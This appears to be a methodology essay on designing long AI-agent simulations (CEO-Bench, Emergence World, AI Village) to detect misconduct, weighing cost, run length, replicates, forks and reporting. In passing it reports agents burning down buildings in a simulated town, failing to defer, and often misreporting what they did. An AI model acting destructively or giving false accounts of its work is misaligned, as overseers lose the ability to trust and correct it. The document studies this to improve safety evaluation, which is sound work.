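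*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is the best guide to the price of simulating a business. Agents managed a fictional software company for up to 500 simulated days, with three runs per model. Published costs for the best runs ranged from $1.19 for Gemini 3 Flash, which went bankrupt by day 150, to $348.49 for Claude Opus 4.8. A run of *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents, cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. Akkil and colleagues give no dollar figure for Emergence World in the main text of their paper, and Epoch AI lists no price for a run of Vending-Bench 2.

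At these prices, ten replicates of a simulated business on an expensive model would cost about $3,500. Cost is therefore a weak reason to run such a simulation only once, though it is a good reason for a project like AI Village to rely on a single run.

### Cheap models and conclusions about flagships

Akkil and colleagues, who chose cheaper models to save money, describe their study as a comparison of models from the same price tier. But the Claude town ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much more expensive than Gemini 3 Flash. In CEO-Bench, Sonnet 4.6's best run cost about 15 cents per simulated day and Gemini 3 Flash's cost less than one cent, a ratio of about 18. The ratio in Emergence World may differ because the scaffold and task were different. Still, the Claude town may have been peaceful and the Gemini town violent partly because the study compared a mid-priced model with a cheap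 one.

It is also hard to predict how a flagship would differ from a cheap model, since it can earn far more in its best run and still fail more often. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best run with $11.3 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Gemini 3.5 Flash survived all three of its runs but never finished with more than $75,126.

This matters most for claims about deferral. A cheap model may be unable to work out that waiting would bring a better result, or to stick to that decision for days, so its failure to defer is weak evidence about a flagship model. It could also be a mistake to assume that a stronger model would repeat a cheap model's destructive behavior, because it might not share whatever made Gemini 3 Flash burn down buildings.

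A partial check can be inexpensive. The Grok town died out in about four days, so a few four-day runs on xAI's flagship model would show whether a town running on that model collapses just as fast.

### The cost of reading the logs

Budgets for long runs often cover the model but not the people needed to read its output. AI Village's published records include about 1.14 million turns of computer use. Reading each turn for ten seconds would take one person about 3,200 hours, or 79 forty-hour weeks. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, that would cost about $127,000, slightly more than running the village for a year at $10,000 a month. Binksmith accepts that his team misses much of what happens and can report only a fraction of it.

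A model can do the first reading, but this also costs money. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how computer-use agents recover from errors, one set of 184 runs cost about $260 to produce with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5. Having another model judge them added $120. People then need to check what the model flagged and some of what it didn't.

One 60-day run produces about as much text as four 15-day runs, but to explain an offence on day 50, a reader may have to go back through seven weeks of notes. Replicates are easier to compare fairly, because readers can apply one set of definitions to all of them without knowing which condition each came from.

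### One budget of 60 run-days

Suppose a team has a budget of 60 run-days, where a run-day is one day of one run. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one offence for four ways of dividing them. In the column headed "Constant hazard", the hazard is 0.03 a day throughout. In "Only after day 20", it is zero for the first 20 days and 0.03 a day after that. In "Half of histories", early chance events give half of all runs a hazard of 0.06 a day, and the rest never offend.

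| Plan | Constant hazard | Only after day 20 | Half of histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 60-day run | 83% | 70% | 49% |
| Two 30-day runs | 83% | 45% | 66% |
| Four 15-day runs | 83% | 0% | 76% |
| One 30-day run and six 5-day forks from day 25 | 83% | 70% | 49% |

With a constant hazard of 0.03 per day, the chance of seeing at least one offence depends only on the total number of days simulated, so every way of dividing 60 days gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.03 × 60), or 83%. If offences are possible only after day 20, a single 60-day run has 40 days in which one could occur, and its chance is 1 − e^(−0.03 × 40), or 70%. The 15-day runs would show no offences because they all end before day 20.

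If half of all histories are harmless, the long run has a 50% chance of being one of them, and no extra length will help. Its chance of showing an offence is

½ × (1 − e^(−0.06 × 60)) = 49%.

Each 15-day run has a chance of ½ × (1 − e^(−0.06 × 15)), or about 30%, and four together have a chance of 1 − 0.70⁴, or 76%. Dividing the budget into even shorter runs adds little, since 60 one-day runs would reach only 83%.

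Detecting deferral therefore takes longer runs, while detecting path dependence takes more of them, so no single split is best for both. Whether two 30-day runs are a good compromise depends on when offences become possible. If they became possible on day 10, two 30-day runs would have a 70% chance of showing a delayed offence and a 66% chance in the case of the harmless half, which is better on average than either extreme. If they became possible on day 30, the two runs would have no chance of showing the delayed offence. The researcher doesn't know the date in advance, since finding it is one reason for the experiment.

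These figures assume that the runs are independent, that reviewers catch every offence, and that chance settles the course of each run almost immediately. They also concern only whether an offence appears, not how often. Estimating the share of runs that would contain an offence takes many runs, because after a single 60-day run without one, the upper bound on that share is still 95%.

The table also assumes that day 50 costs no more than day 5. In *StoreBench*, most of the cost comes from input, because the agent rereads its growing history on every turn. Without trimming, the cost of each day would rise in proportion to the day's number, and one 60-day run would cost as much as sixteen 15-day runs. Scaffolds for long runs usually prevent this. CEO-Bench's scaffold clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the system prompt and a memory file.

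Each run also takes time and money to set up, which favours fewer runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight person-hours and $50 preparing their agent's computer and accounts, though a team could automate much of this for later replicates. On the other hand, four 15-day runs can be done in parallel and finish in 15 days, which leaves less time for the provider to change or retire the model.

### Designs that combine length and number

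A team can make one long run and fork it at chosen points. In the table, the plan with six forks does exactly as well as the 60-day run in all three cases, and the forks can also help show what caused an offence. But forking works only if the team picks the right day. Forks from day 10 would have ended on day 15, before any offence was possible. If the danger began on day 40, the 60-day run would still have a 45% chance of showing it, and the forked plan would have no chance. The forks also don't help measure path dependence, because they all share the same first 25 days.

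Forks are cheap if a team can save the state of the whole simulation. Without a saved state, the team can sometimes rebuild one by repeating the agent's recorded actions, as *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* does. The replay needs no model calls, so the team pays only for what the agent does after the branch point. Replay works only if the same actions lead to the same state, which rules out the live internet.

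Short pilots can help a team decide where to look. Kapoor and colleagues made two dry runs before their App Store test and found many faults in the scaffold. But a pilot can't show what happens after it ends, and its early days may be a poor guide to the rest. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million in the middle of its best run and finished with $33,260. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents so, no model they tested finished above its starting balance, although three did over 500 days. A team that uses a pilot to choose a moment worth studying also needs new runs to test what it thinks it found there, because what drew its attention may have been an accident.

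Using a cheap model for the replicates and a flagship for one long run saves a lot of money. A short StoreBench task costs about $1 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $31 with Claude Fable 5. The cheap runs can show whether the simulation works and how much its outcomes vary, but they don't estimate how often the flagship would misbehave. They may also end before the period of interest. For the price of one Opus 4.8 run in CEO-Bench, a team could buy more than 290 runs of Gemini 3 Flash, but all three published Gemini runs went bankrupt by day 150, so they provide no data on day 300.

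Simulated time is the cheapest way to get both longer runs and more runs, because the software can skip the hours when nothing happens. But the agent meets only the people and events that the designers provided. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because its simulated suppliers, which are language models, can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Their own simulator avoids this by using fixed rules for almost everything, but an agent can't deceive a customer made of equations in conversation, which limits the misconduct that can appear. Skipping quiet periods may also slow drift per calendar day, since an agent that wakes less often writes fewer notes.

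Replicates in a simulator may share a random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, as well as a starting state. Chen and colleagues ran every model three times with the same seed, which makes comparisons between models fairer. But three runs with one seed mainly show how much the agent's choices vary, and may understate how much results would vary if the market's chance events also differed. A team interested in propensity should vary the seed too.

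Several groups could instead pool their logs, so that each pays for only one or two long runs. Pooling would make it easier to find rare behaviour, but a rate calculated from the pooled logs could be badly wrong. Suppose 20 groups each do one run and two see a serious offence. If both of those groups publish their logs but only three of the other 18 do, the pooled rate is 40% instead of 10%.

The groups' scaffolds would also differ. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took far fewer turns per simulated day, and performed worse, in the coding scaffolds sold by their makers than in a minimal one. AI Village, by contrast, ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. Because that was an informal judgment about two agents, and about their competence rather than their conduct, it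 would be safer to analyse each scaffold separately.

### A reporting checklist

Whichever design a team chooses, its report should include:

- every run it started, including pilots and discarded runs, with the reason for discarding each one
- the rule for ending a run, and whether the team fixed it in advance
- dated predictions and definitions of offences, written before the run
- the versions of the model, scaffold and prompts, and the company that served the model
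- every intervention, with its time, exact text and reason
- saved states from several points in the run
- full logs, including the prompts the model received

CEO-Bench does well on the number of runs. Chen and colleagues mainly analyse each model's best run, which would be a poor choice for a safety study, but they also plot all three and release every agent's actions. Vending-Bench 2 has a fixed length and five runs per model, but its headline score is only their mean, which doesn't show the variance between runs. Backlund and Petersson wrote that nobody should consider the original benchmark solved until models combine high profits with low variance.

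A rule for discarding runs can be hard to apply. *StoreBench* repeats runs that fail because of infrastructure and keeps those in which the model fails. But one of Carlini's agents accidentally ended its own loop with a command that killed the program it was running in. A reviewer could reasonably put that run in either category, so the report should list each discarded run along with the rule. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues set a good example by leaving out one scaffold's results, and saying why, after they found from their logs that it had leaked data.

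*StoreBench* also has the most exact record of versions. For each run, it stores identifiers for the source code, the software image and the starting data, so another team can tell whether it has the same ones. Model versions are harder to identify. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that services that pass requests to several providers may by default supply versions of a model compressed to different degrees under one name, so the report should name the company that served the model.

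Emergence World reports its run length and model names, and Akkil and colleagues promise prompts and logs for one run per town. They don't give the number of runs or describe any predictions they made beforehand. One of their agents, a Claude agent in the mixed town called Lovely, did publish four predictions with probabilities on day 12 so that others could score them later. Andon FM's operators published the dates of their model changes but not the date they moved to a new scaffold.

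Kapoor and colleagues give an unusually thorough account of the interventions in their App Store test. They count five and explain that four resulted from Apple's requirements or faults in their own set-up.

### AI Village's data release

Of the main projects, AI Village has come closest to publishing full logs. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, announced in June 2026 and updated roughly weekly, covers more than a year. It contains the computer-use turns with their screenshots, about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and the dates of about 45 goals. A change log dates edits to prompts, tools, memory and the list of agents, and AI Digest tells researchers to read this log before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

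Outsiders can now check several doubtful points. The chat table records who spoke and when, so it should show whether any viewer was talking to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its plea for help in July 2025. The memory entries should show when a false claim first entered an agent's notes.

AI Digest warns that agents often misreport what they did, so a researcher should compare the agents' accounts with the screenshots. The daily summaries also contain errors, and the models that wrote them did not see inside the computer sessions. The dataset counts 2 April 2025 as day 1, while the FAQ dates the start to 1 April, so a timeline should use the timestamps.

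Researchers must apply for access, and the team reviews each request by hand. This protects the people whose messages appear in the logs, but it slows independent checking.

The release doesn't add a replicate, and it doesn't allow an exact fork because it contains no copies of the agents' disks, the scaffold's code is not public, and the team left out the raw records of what each model received. AI Digest says it may give vetted researchers those records. With them, researchers could at least repeatedly send a model the exact prompt that preceded an offence and count how often it makes the same choice, if its maker still offers the model.
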